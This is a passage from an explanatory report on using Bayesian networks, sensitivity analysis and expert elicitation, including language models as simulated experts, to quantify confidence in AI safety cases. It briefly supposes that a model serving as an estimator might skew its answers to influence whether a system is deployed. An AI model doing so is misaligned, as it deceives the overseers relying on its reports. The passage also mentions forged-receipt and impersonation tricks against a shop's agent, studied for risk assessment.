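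Confirming that the process was good raises the probability of acceptable use by almost as much as passing the test did. But auditors can make mistakes, so their approval should be a separate node with an arrow from the process node. If they approve 90% of good processes and 30% of poor ones, the probability of acceptable use after a pass and an approval is 93.8%, compared with 95.8% when the process is known to be good.

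The last confirmation is the hardest to get before deployment, because the shop can only estimate from old messages or a small trial how well conditions over the next 90 days will match the tests. A careful team would probably also study the shop's customers before writing its tests, which would make a match more likely. The network omits this effect because it has no arrow from process to conditions.

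The tables also limit how high the probability of acceptable use can go. It would be 99% even if the shop knew that the agent was safe and that conditions matched, so no number of passed tests could raise it to 99.9%. To reach 99.9%, someone would have to justify a higher probability of acceptable use for safe agents, or the shop would have to change the system, for example by lowering the refund limit.

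The same network can help investigate a failure. In their cyber-threat paper, Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning, in which an analyst enters an outcome and the network updates the probabilities of its possible causes. Suppose the agent passes, the shop deploys it, and it loses more than £5,000. The probability that the agent was unsafe rises from 6.5% to 60%. The probability that conditions did not match rises from 20% to 45%, and the probability of a poor process rises from 29% to 66%. If investigators then find that conditions did not match, the probability that the agent was unsafe falls to 30%, because the mismatch could explain the losses.

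### Which numbers matter most?

The assessor will be unsure of most of these probabilities. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the answer changes when one of them changes. An obvious candidate is the 60% pass rate for unsafe agents from a poor process, since the shop is unlikely to have seen many such agents. With x as that pass rate:

P(safe | pass) = 0.83125 / (0.83475 + 0.09x)

The numerator is the share of all agents that are safe and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass, whether safe or not. With x at 0.60, the result is 93.5%, as before. With x at 0.90, it is 90.8%. If a poor process could produce a test as severe as a good one, x would be 0.10 and the result would be 98.5%.

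*Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) proves that any posterior probability in a network of this kind is a ratio of two linear functions of any one entry in its probability tables, as long as the other probabilities in the same row change in proportion. At most three numbers determine the curve relating the posterior to the entry, so software can find it from a few calculations instead of trying every value.

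*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes a common summary, the slope of the curve at the assessor's current estimate. For acceptable use after a pass, the steepest slope belongs to the 99% entry, for safe agents in matching conditions. Lowering it by one percentage point lowers the answer by about three-quarters of a point. But a steep slope matters less if the assessor is confident of the number, so it also helps to try the largest change that seems plausible:

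| Entry | Original value | New value | Acceptable in use after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 91.1% |
| Unsafe agents from a poor process that pass | 60% | 90% | 88.9% |
| Agents from a poor process that are safe | 70% | 50% | 87.7% |
| Conditions match | 80% | 50% | 86.9% |
| Safe agents that are acceptable without a match | 85% | 50% | 84.5% |

With these ranges, the largest drop comes from doubt about how a safe agent would behave in unfamiliar conditions. More tests of the same kind would not resolve this doubt, so the shop would learn more from a small trial with real customers, or from new tests that cover the missing kinds of conversation.

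Changing one number at a time can underestimate how far the answer could fall. If the first two changes in the table are both right, the answer falls by 6.9 points to 84.2%, whereas adding the separate drops gives only 5.6 points. The combination is quite likely, because an assessor who is too optimistic about what a poor process produces may also be too optimistic about its tests. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop report that conclusions from AI risk models can change significantly across the plausible values of their inputs. When they do, the range of results is more useful to the shop than a single percentage.

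Varying the numbers does not show whether the arrows are right. Suppose the builder had left out the arrow from process to test and used the average pass rate for all unsafe agents, which is 46%. A pass would still give 91.1%, so the mistake would not be visible there. But confirming a good process would then give 94.2% instead of 95.8%, and finding a poor one would give 82.6% instead of 79.3%. The network would understate how much the quality of the process matters.

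### Attackers who adapt

Fraud against the shop could create a loop. Attackers find a trick that works, the shop improves its safeguards in response to the losses, and the attackers then look for a trick that gets past the new safeguards. A Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop, so it cannot represent this process with one node for attackers and one for safeguards.

Biologists have the same difficulty with genes that regulate one another. *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018) describes the usual solution, a dynamic Bayesian network, in which each variable has a copy for each point in time. *Bayesian Networks for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) calls each set of copies a time slice. Arrows between slices run only forward in time, so they cannot form a loop. For example, a trick that works in March can affect the safeguards in April, which can affect which tricks work in May.

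The builder does not have to design every slice by hand. As defined in *A Stable Distance Persistence Homology for Dynamic Bayesian Network Clustering* (2026), a dynamic network consists of a network for the starting point and another for a single step forward, which repeats as often as necessary. If each month depends only on the one before, the probability of a whole history is:

P(month 1, …, month n) = P(month 1) × P(month 2 | month 1) × … × P(month n | month n − 1)

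Suppose attackers have no working trick when the agent goes live. If they had none the month before, there is a 10% chance that they have one this month. If they had one, there is a 60% chance that the shop has stopped it and a 40% chance that it still works. The probability of a working trick is then 10% in the first month, 13% in the second (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 13.9% in the third, and it levels off at about 14.3%. If the shop never responded, the probability would reach 72% by the twelfth month.

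Even with the shop's repairs, the chance that attackers have a working trick in at least one month is 27% over three months and 72% over a year. A result for the first 90 days therefore does not simply carry over to the rest of the year.

The example assumes that the monthly chances stay the same, but they would change if attackers learned from each failed attempt or if a new AI tool made it easier to find tricks. Barons and colleagues say that a full report of a dynamic network should include its timing, the arrows within and between slices, and whether its probabilities stay constant over time.

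Time slices also make a network harder to fill in. A two-state node's table doubles in size if the node also depends on its own previous state. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues accept that time slices are feasible but warn that they add many uncertain numbers. One alternative is to use a simpler network and update it often. Another is to simulate how individual attackers and defenders respond to one another. For the shop, it may be enough to keep the five-node network, enter actual losses each month, and rebuild the network when the fraud team finds a new kind of trick.

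## Where do the conditional probabilities come from?

Some conditional probabilities can come from data. The shop, for example, could plant faults in copies of its agent and count how many its tests find. But most of the probabilities in a network for a new AI system have no such data, so experts have to estimate them, and there can be many.

Suppose a node has three states and five parents, each also with three states. The parents' states can combine in 3⁵ = 243 ways, so the node's table has 243 rows. The three probabilities in a row add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and the table needs 2 × 243 = 486 numbers. At two minutes per number, one node would take an expert about 16 hours.

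Fenton, Neil and Caballero (2007), in *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, found that all kinds of inconsistencies arise when experts fill in a table of even 125 entries, the size needed for a five-state node with two five-state parents. Builders can instead ask experts for a few numbers and calculate the rest with a formula. Each formula assumes something about how the parents combine to affect the node, and the assumption can be wrong.

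### Filling a table from a few numbers

The noisy-OR formula suits a node that is either true or false and has several possible causes, each able to produce the effect by itself. The expert gives one probability per cause, the chance that this cause alone would be enough. The formula then multiplies the chances that each cause present fails:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a forged receipt tricks the shop's agent 20% of the time and a false claim to be a manager does so 10% of the time. A noisy-OR model treats the two as independent, so a customer who tries both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. With five causes, experts have to estimate five numbers instead of the 32 in a full table. Fenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts gave better answers for noisy-OR numbers than for full tables.

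Noisy-OR assumes that causes neither help nor hinder one another, so it cannot represent a forged receipt that might rarely work alone but nearly always work once the agent believes it is talking to a manager. It also assumes that the list of causes is complete, unless the builder adds a "leak", a small probability that the effect happens for some other reason. A leak of 2% raises the 28% to 29.4%. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present a method from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They set the leak to zero for simplicity, while accepting that they had not listed every path. If an attack has unknown routes, a leak of zero makes the estimated probability of success too low.

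Ranked nodes are for ordered scales such as low, medium and high. Each state covers an equal part of a hidden scale from 0 to 1, so with three states "low" runs from 0 to one third. The expert gives each parent a weight and says how much uncertainty remains once the parents are known. The child then follows a normal distribution, cut off at 0 and 1 and centred on the weighted mean of the parents:

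centre = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Fenton and colleagues use an example with three parents and weights in the ratio 2:3:5. If the first parent is high, the second medium and the third low, the centre, calculated from the midpoint of each state, is (2 × 0.833 + 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.167)/10, or 0.4. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that the child is low is 25%, medium 74% and high under 1%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probabilities are 36%, 55% and 9%. The node with five parents needs five weights and one standard deviation instead of the 486 numbers.

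A weighted mean lets a good parent make up for a bad one, which is often false. In one of the group's commercial projects, an expert said that testing works only with both good staff and enough effort, although very good staff can compensate a little for a lack of effort. Fenton and colleagues represent this with a weighted minimum, which pulls the centre towards the worst parent:

centre = the smallest value, over all parents i, of (wᵢxᵢ + sum of the other parents) / (wᵢ + n − 1)

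The expert said that very poor staff with very high effort should give a result near "very low", and that very good staff with very low effort should give a result near "low". Fenton and colleagues illustrate the formula with weights of 3 for staff and 1 for effort. On a five-state scale, using midpoints, these weights centre the two results at 0.30 and 0.50, which are "low" and "medium". Weights of 9 and 3 give 0.18 and 0.30, which match the expert's description. A builder should therefore calculate a few rows of the probability table and show them to the expert before accepting the weights.

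Ranked nodes also allow only one peak in each row. They cannot represent a belief that a new safeguard will probably either work very well or fail badly. They cannot directly represent a parent that does harm at both ends of its scale, such as workload, which hurts concentration when it is too heavy or too light. In that case, Fenton and colleagues suggest adding a node that sorts workloads into normal and abnormal.

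The third shortcut is to ask for a few complete rows and interpolate between them. In the simplest version, the expert fills in only the best and worst rows:

P(row) = P(worst row) + s × [P(best row) − P(worst row)]

Here s is a weighted score that runs from 0, when every parent is in its worst state, to 1, when every parent is in its best. Suppose an agent is safe with probability 90% in the best row and 30% in the worst. If the five parents have equal weights and four are in their best state, s is 0.8 and the formula gives 78%. That would be badly wrong if the fifth parent were the training data and someone had tampered with it, because good testing would not make the agent safe. Straight-line interpolation cannot represent a single decisive factor or a sudden jump in probability.

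In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (1998), Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues used a more careful version for the performance of a design process. They asked which parents mattered most and which conditions made good outcomes more likely. They then built a smaller table for the important parents and let the less important ones raise or lower its probabilities linearly. The expert could test the finished network with hypothetical evidence and correct whatever looked wrong. Littlewood and colleagues call the result a first, unvalidated version. *The practice of qualitative parameterisation in the development of Bayesian networks* (2024) reports that it is common to start with rough numbers like this, which capture only the intended behaviour, before filling in the tables rigorously.

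Interpolation can also cover different levels of AI ability. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts answered for five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours on these tasks. The researchers fitted a curve through the five points, giving less weight to those where the experts disagreed more. They intended the curve to show a trend, not precise values between the points. Several experts thought the two hardest tasks were on a different level from the rest, and a smooth curve can hide that kind of jump.

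### How to ask an expert

All these formulas still need some numbers from experts, whose answers depend on how the questions are asked. Asking in a structured way is called elicitation. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The second figure is a conditional probability that could be entered directly in a network's probability table.

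SaferAI's method follows a protocol called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. The organisers train the experts in good forecasting habits, word the questions carefully and set short exercises that let people check their own certainty.
2. Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two. They also write down their reasons.
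3. The experts discuss the estimates and reasons, while experienced forecasters question them.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
5. The organisers combine the second sets mathematically.

The protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level because this seems to reduce overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% range. Finally, SaferAI's software repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws a value for every entry from that expert's answers. This keeps each expert's judgements together, which matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step of an attack may be pessimistic about the others. Averaging each entry separately would hide how much two experts' full sets of answers differ.

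IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. The other main choices are the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) and mathematician Roger Cooke's method. The methods differ mostly in how experts interact and who decides the final figure.

| Method | How the experts interact | Where the final figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They stay anonymous, and a facilitator sends round a summary of estimates and reasons after each round | The mean or median, once the estimates have settled |
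| IDEA | They discuss their first estimates, then answer again in private | An average of the second answers, whether or not they agree |
| SHELF | They write down private judgements, then talk them through with a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees an impartial observer of the discussion would hold |
| Cooke's method | They usually answer separately | A weighted average that favours experts who did well on test questions |

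Anonymity in Delphi makes it harder for a senior person to sway the others, but also harder to notice misunderstandings. In IDEA, experts use discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach agreement. SHELF produces a single distribution that the group can explain, though a forceful member may have shaped it.

Cooke's method is the only one of the four that tests the experts. Each expert first answers questions whose answers the organisers already know. Suppose two experts each give 90% ranges for ten such questions. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of the answers. If the first expert's ranges contain nine and the second's contain four, the first gets much more weight, especially if the first's ranges are also narrow, since anyone can capture every answer with wide enough ranges. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the experts' estimates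 for the real question are 10% and 40%, the combined estimate is 16%, instead of the 25% that equal weights would give. The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones, so good test questions for the shop would concern earlier agents whose losses are now known.

Eliciting probabilities from experts takes time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) puts a typical three-round Delphi study at three to four months, and cites a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine took part. A single model of a ransomware attack, with ten factors and five levels of AI ability, required 50 sets of estimates from each participant.

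### How good are the estimates?

An expert is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they consider 70% likely turn out to be true. Most entries in a safety network will never be checked against outcomes, but a recent biology trial made it possible to check some expert predictions. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half of them could use language models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 77 included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts.

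| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median prediction for novices with language models was five times too high. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and that this is only one trial, so we can't conclude that forecasters generally beat specialists. But the trial does show that a whole panel can be wrong in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error. Here the error exaggerated the danger, but an equally large underestimate would be much more serious in a safety case.

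Experts also misread questions. In the malware pilot, the researchers excluded two people's answers after conversations confirmed that both had misunderstood what they were estimating. The pilot's two discussion groups received the same material, but their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, according to a later calculation by Lorenz and Fritz. Participants had only 15 minutes for each task, and only seven experts answered every question. Even so, a difference of that size in an important conditional probability could change a network's conclusion.

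*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI's larger study, looked at whether experts with unusual opinions also gave wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts were therefore about as certain when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

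The questions put to experts can also be a problem. Krys, replying online to a critic of SaferAI's approach, acknowledged that some experts saw little connection between the benchmark task they were shown and the step of the attack they had to estimate. An expert can still give a number in that case, and readers could not tell from the finished table whether it was well founded.

There is also some evidence that experts notice wrong probabilities. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in a draft model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity specialist for review. The specialist objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and spotting someone else's wrong number may well be easier than producing a right one.

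### Treating an estimate as imaginary data

An expert's estimate does not have to be permanent. A builder can treat it as if it came from a certain number of imaginary observations, called its equivalent sample size, and add real observations as they arrive. If the estimate is p and counts as n observations, and the effect then occurs in k out of m real cases, the new estimate is:

(n × p + k) / (n + m)

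For example, the biology trial's published percentages correspond to four successes among 77 novices who had language models. If the forecasters' 27% counts as 10 imaginary observations, 2.7 of them successes, the updated estimate is (2.7 + 4)/(10 + 77), or 7.7%. If it counts as 100 observations, the estimate is 17.5%. With enough data, both estimates would be close to the true rate.

The equivalent sample size also determines how uncertain the estimate is. Builders usually represent this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. An estimate of 70% that counts as 10 observations has a 95% range of about 40% to 93%, while one that counts as 100 has a range of about 61% to 79%. A builder can also calculate the equivalent sample size from an expert's range. If the expert's best guess is 30% and they are 80% sure that the true value is between 20% and 40%, the estimate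 counts as about 33 observations. SaferAI similarly fits Beta distributions to its experts' ranges.

An overconfident expert gives too narrow a range, which makes the initial estimate look more precise than it is. The estimate then counts as too many observations, so real data take longer to correct it.

Some rows of a table also have less data than others. A thousand past cases spread over 243 rows would average about four per row, and the dangerous combinations would probably have fewer, because developers try to avoid them. One such entry is the shop's 60% probability that an unsafe agent from a poor process passes the test. The shop could build 20 deliberately unsafe agents and test them with a weak process. If the shop counts the 60% as 10 observations and 8 of the 20 agents pass, the new estimate is (6 + 8)/30, or 47%. This estimate is better only if the planted faults are as hard to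 find as accidental ones, which is again a matter of judgement.

### Language models as experts

Because experts are scarce and slow, several groups have asked language models for the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues did this by adapting the Delphi method. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event. The program then gave every copy a summary of the answers and asked again, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

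The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel's estimates were less extreme than the Metaculus community's and, on these questions, better calibrated. The researchers point out that the community's final forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news, which should have favoured the humans.

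This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell which events were more likely. The panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, so disagreement gave some indication of its reliability, though the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

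Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to estimate how likely eight defeaters of the cyber safety case were to hold. They ran the whole procedure ten times, and the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. But seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, although the defeaters ranged from undisclosed attacks to biased evaluators. All seven may really be about equally likely. The model may also estimate about two-thirds for any plausible defeater, and rerunning it would not reveal this.

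The panel's way of combining answers has a similar weakness because, unlike Cooke's method, it doesn't weight forecasters by their accuracy. It gave the most weight to copies that changed their estimates least between rounds, on the theory that consistent forecasters are more credible.

SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists and compared the simulated estimates with those of its nine human experts. For probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker completes a given step, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. Estimating the total loss involves multiplying these quantities, so if the simulated figures for attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack were each half the human ones, the estimated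 loss would be one eighth as large. The two panels' totals did differ widely.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but their estimates were less consistent across tasks. The prompt said that the imagined AI could do every task up to a certain difficulty, so an AI that could do a harder task should help attackers at least as much. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for the harder task. The human experts had seen all the tasks together, which may have made it easier for them to stay consistent.

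### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Lorenz and Fritz tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, against known benchmark scores. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, described the other agents and their scores, and asked a simulated panel to estimate the missing score. Across three benchmarks, the two models' panels were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized those results.

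This is much better evidence than agreement between reruns, and it shows that language models can make accurate estimates when they have relevant information. Most of the accuracy came from knowing the agents' identities. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two. An unreleased system has no reputation, so an assessor would have to describe it in detail. On one benchmark, the panels' largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents they had been shown, as is usually the case with a developer's new frontier model.

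The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Converting those ranges into equivalent sample sizes would probably give the estimates too much weight.

Most entries in a safety network have no known score to check estimates against, so researchers compare simulated panels with human ones instead. In a rerun of the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one of the human groups' on average, much closer than the two human groups were to each other. But matching human experts is a reason to trust a simulated panel only where the experts are right. The median human forecast for the biology trial was five times too high, and a simulated panel that matched it would have been equally wrong.

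Nor do 50 simulated experts amount to 50 opinions. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 50 experts are equivalent to about 2 independent experts, and with a correlation of 0.9, to 1.1. Nobody has measured this correlation for the entries of a safety network, but Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that it is high among copies of one model. When they repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, different roles played by the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after the model was given the summary. The same role played by different models gave answers 4.8 points apart in the first round and 4.4 points apart after the summary. Asking several different models therefore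 adds more than inventing more roles, and the first-round answers are a better guide to uncertainty than the final ones.

Different models can misread a question in the same way, as happened in the ransomware study. The question was about the size of a payment, and the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In each of the two simulated panels, four of the five experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the written reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and the estimates moved close to the human ones. With human experts, that would have meant reconvening the panel. Easy repetition is valuable for this kind of checking, although it cannot confirm that an answer is right.

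Members of a human panel also make shared errors, as the biology trial showed, but they have not all learned from the same data. Jackson and colleagues describe two related studies of language models that supply prior probabilities for statistical models. One found this useful for structured tasks such as classifying patients. The other found that the models disagreed with one another and that their priors were hard to check without known answers. It also found that the models favoured well-documented settings, and new risks from AI are poorly documented almost by definition.

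Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the estimator may be built much like the system under assessment, or may even be the same model. If both share a blind spot, such as not recognising a new kind of manipulation, the estimator will assign a low probability to a weakness that the system has. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise that its answers affect whether a system is deployed, and adjust them to influence the decision. An assessor can reduce the risk from shared blind spots by using models from several developers and having human experts estimate the probabilities that affect the conclusion most. Cooke's test questions would help with both human experts and models, and past evaluations are a good source of these questions, provided that the results have never been published.

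## Can a network replace the written safety argument?

Once the shop has filled in the network's tables, it could send a reviewer the network alone or a written safety case with the network attached. Researchers disagree about how the network should relate to the written argument. Some treat the network as the safety case, some build it from the written argument, and others use it only to examine an argument that assessors have already accepted.

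### Three positions

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviews twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. In three of them, including SERENE's, the network replaces the written argument. The developer then has only the network to keep up to date, but its probability tables contain numbers without reasons. A reviewer with a specific doubt about an entry of 80% can't see why its author chose that number and can only suggest a different one. The network's builder could write down the reasons, but they would form a written safety argument, which the network was supposed to replace.

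One of the patterns in SERENE's manual calculates a system's safety from the frequency and severity of its failures, and Graydon and Holloway found a fault in it. They imagined two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. The most frequent failure is the mildest in the first system and the most severe in the second, where the expected harm is about a million times greater. The pattern gives both systems the same result because it doesn't record which severity goes with which frequency. A written argument that dealt with each failure in turn would have kept that information.

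In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli build a network from a written argument. Their example is an experimental unmanned aircraft whose autopilot has to calculate the angle at which the wing meets the air. The argument relies partly on the specification having the right formula and on a proof that the code meets the specification. In the network, confidence in the calculation centres on the average of confidence in the specification and confidence in the proof. With 90% confidence in the proof and 10% in the specification, the average is 50%, even though a proof that the code follows a wrong formula is no reason to trust the answer.

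Bloomfield and Rushby describe this method as automated. Denney and colleagues call the construction only "potentially automatable", and they want the numbers to support the written argument rather than replace it.

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after an argument has passed two checks. Assessors first check that the conclusion follows from the claims and evidence. They then search for defeaters, and either resolve each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the same approach, excludes the resulting numbers from overall decisions. The numbers are meant to help assessors track weak and strong parts of an argument, compare arguments and judge the risks that remain.

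### What an argument tree leaves out

A safety argument is usually a tree, with lines connecting each claim to its support. Two claims in distant branches can depend on the same person, tool or assumption without any line between them, but a Bayesian network would have to include that shared dependence.

A problem with a real safety case prompted *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025). After the case was finished, engineers discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, but the argument tree did not show which tests those were.

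They then wrote a 105-node safety case for an imaginary train-control system and labelled the evidence with details such as who had produced it, who had approved it and when. A program searched the labels for suspicious patterns and found that one approver, "Jane Green", had signed off a 29-page report in under three hours and had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When the program reduced confidence in everything she had approved, confidence in the top-level claim fell by 68%. The 68% figure depends on invented numbers, but a reader would not have found the problem in any line of the original tree.

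Ignoring a shared cause can make confidence too high or too low. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in each of two reports, and the only doubt is whether the person who approved both was competent. Then either both reports are sound or neither is, so the assessor should be 90% confident in the conclusion whether it needs both reports or just one. Treating the reports as independent would give 81% if it needs both and 99% if either is enough.

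Software cannot work out links that are missing from the argument tree. Bloomfield and Rushby say that turning an argument into a network therefore requires "a creative act". *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the process more systematic by assigning a mathematical operation to every line in the diagram. The analyst still has to decide whether two pieces of evidence are independent, and how likely a conclusion would be if its premise were false.

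### Rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a network only for steps with complicated dependencies. For the rest, they use simple rules that combine confidence in the sub-claims into confidence in the claim above. They compare the rules on three sub-claims, with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | The conclusion needs every sub-claim, and the assessor assumes the worst about how they are related |
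| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The conclusion needs every sub-claim, and they are independent |
| Chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The conclusion needs every sub-claim, and each is more likely if the earlier ones are true |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each sub-claim covers a separate, equally important part of the problem |
| Largest | The highest of the three | 0.90 | Each sub-claim supports the whole conclusion, but their support overlaps completely |
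| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 | Each sub-claim supports the whole conclusion, and the doubts about them are independent |

The same three inputs can leave a doubt of 45% or 0.3%, depending on the rule used to combine them. The choice of rule can therefore matter far more than the accuracy of the inputs, and the right rule depends on what the sub-claims mean.

Barrett and colleagues give an example in which the conclusion needs every sub-claim. The conclusion is that a developer would take a dangerous AI system out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within the next five days, and then take the system offline within another day. Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities of these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each estimate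 already assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so the product, about 22%, is exact. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% would instead give zero confidence, because the doubts add up to more than 100%.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of separate support is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. If testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%. This calculation holds only if the two methods have different blind spots. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose the assessor is 90% confident that they do, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get an overall confidence of about 89.5%.

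But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Multiplying assumes the conclusion is false whenever the two methods share blind spots, although testing would still support it. Confidence would then be at least 95% under Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for complete overlap. Averaging over both possibilities gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

The averaging rule has a different weakness. In another of their examples, one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, a second for 30%, and everything else for 10%. Confidence in the corresponding sub-claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That average is correct if exactly one of these situations will arise and nobody knows which. If the conclusion is that the system can handle all of them, confidence cannot exceed 80%, the figure for the weakest sub-claim.

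Under all these rules, more confidence in a sub-claim can never reduce confidence in the conclusion, so the rules cannot reproduce Littlewood and Wright's finding that favourable evidence sometimes lowers confidence in the conclusion. An assessor who suspects such an effect needs a network for that step of the argument.

Long arguments are especially hard to support when the conclusion depends on every part. Barrett and colleagues took a piece of the cyber safety case with only seven components and calculated how confident an assessor would have to be in each to reach 95% confidence overall. The answer was 99.3%, whether they multiplied the confidences together or added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 100%. At 90% confidence in each component, the first method would give 48% overall and the second 30%. A similar argument with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in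 each.

Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach for claims about future events, and their own estimates of 48%, 81% and 56% support this. They note that the requirement applies to this structure, and that several separate lines of support for the same claim might ease it. For example, three independent lines of evidence at 82% each would give 99.4%, because the three 18% doubts are multiplied together, but the assessor would have to show that the lines were independent.

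### The incomplete hazard list

Graydon and Holloway tested the twelve methods by making an extreme change to a published example and checking whether the answer still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and they judged the third's example unsuitable.

One of the nine was a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. It supports the claim that a system is safe with evidence that engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, in which confidence is 90%. A separate node represents whether the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed confidence in the list from the original 85% to 99.9%, and then to 0.1%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the lowest value as 0.01%.)

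| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, as reported | Recalculated from the printed inputs | By multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 74.7% | 0.09% |

An assessor who is almost certain that the engineers missed some hazards should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The recalculated figures differ from the reported ones because of another node, which represents whether more information about hazards is obtainable. Its printed value is 85%, but the reported results fit a value of 20%. With the printed value, confidence in safety falls further, but still much too little.

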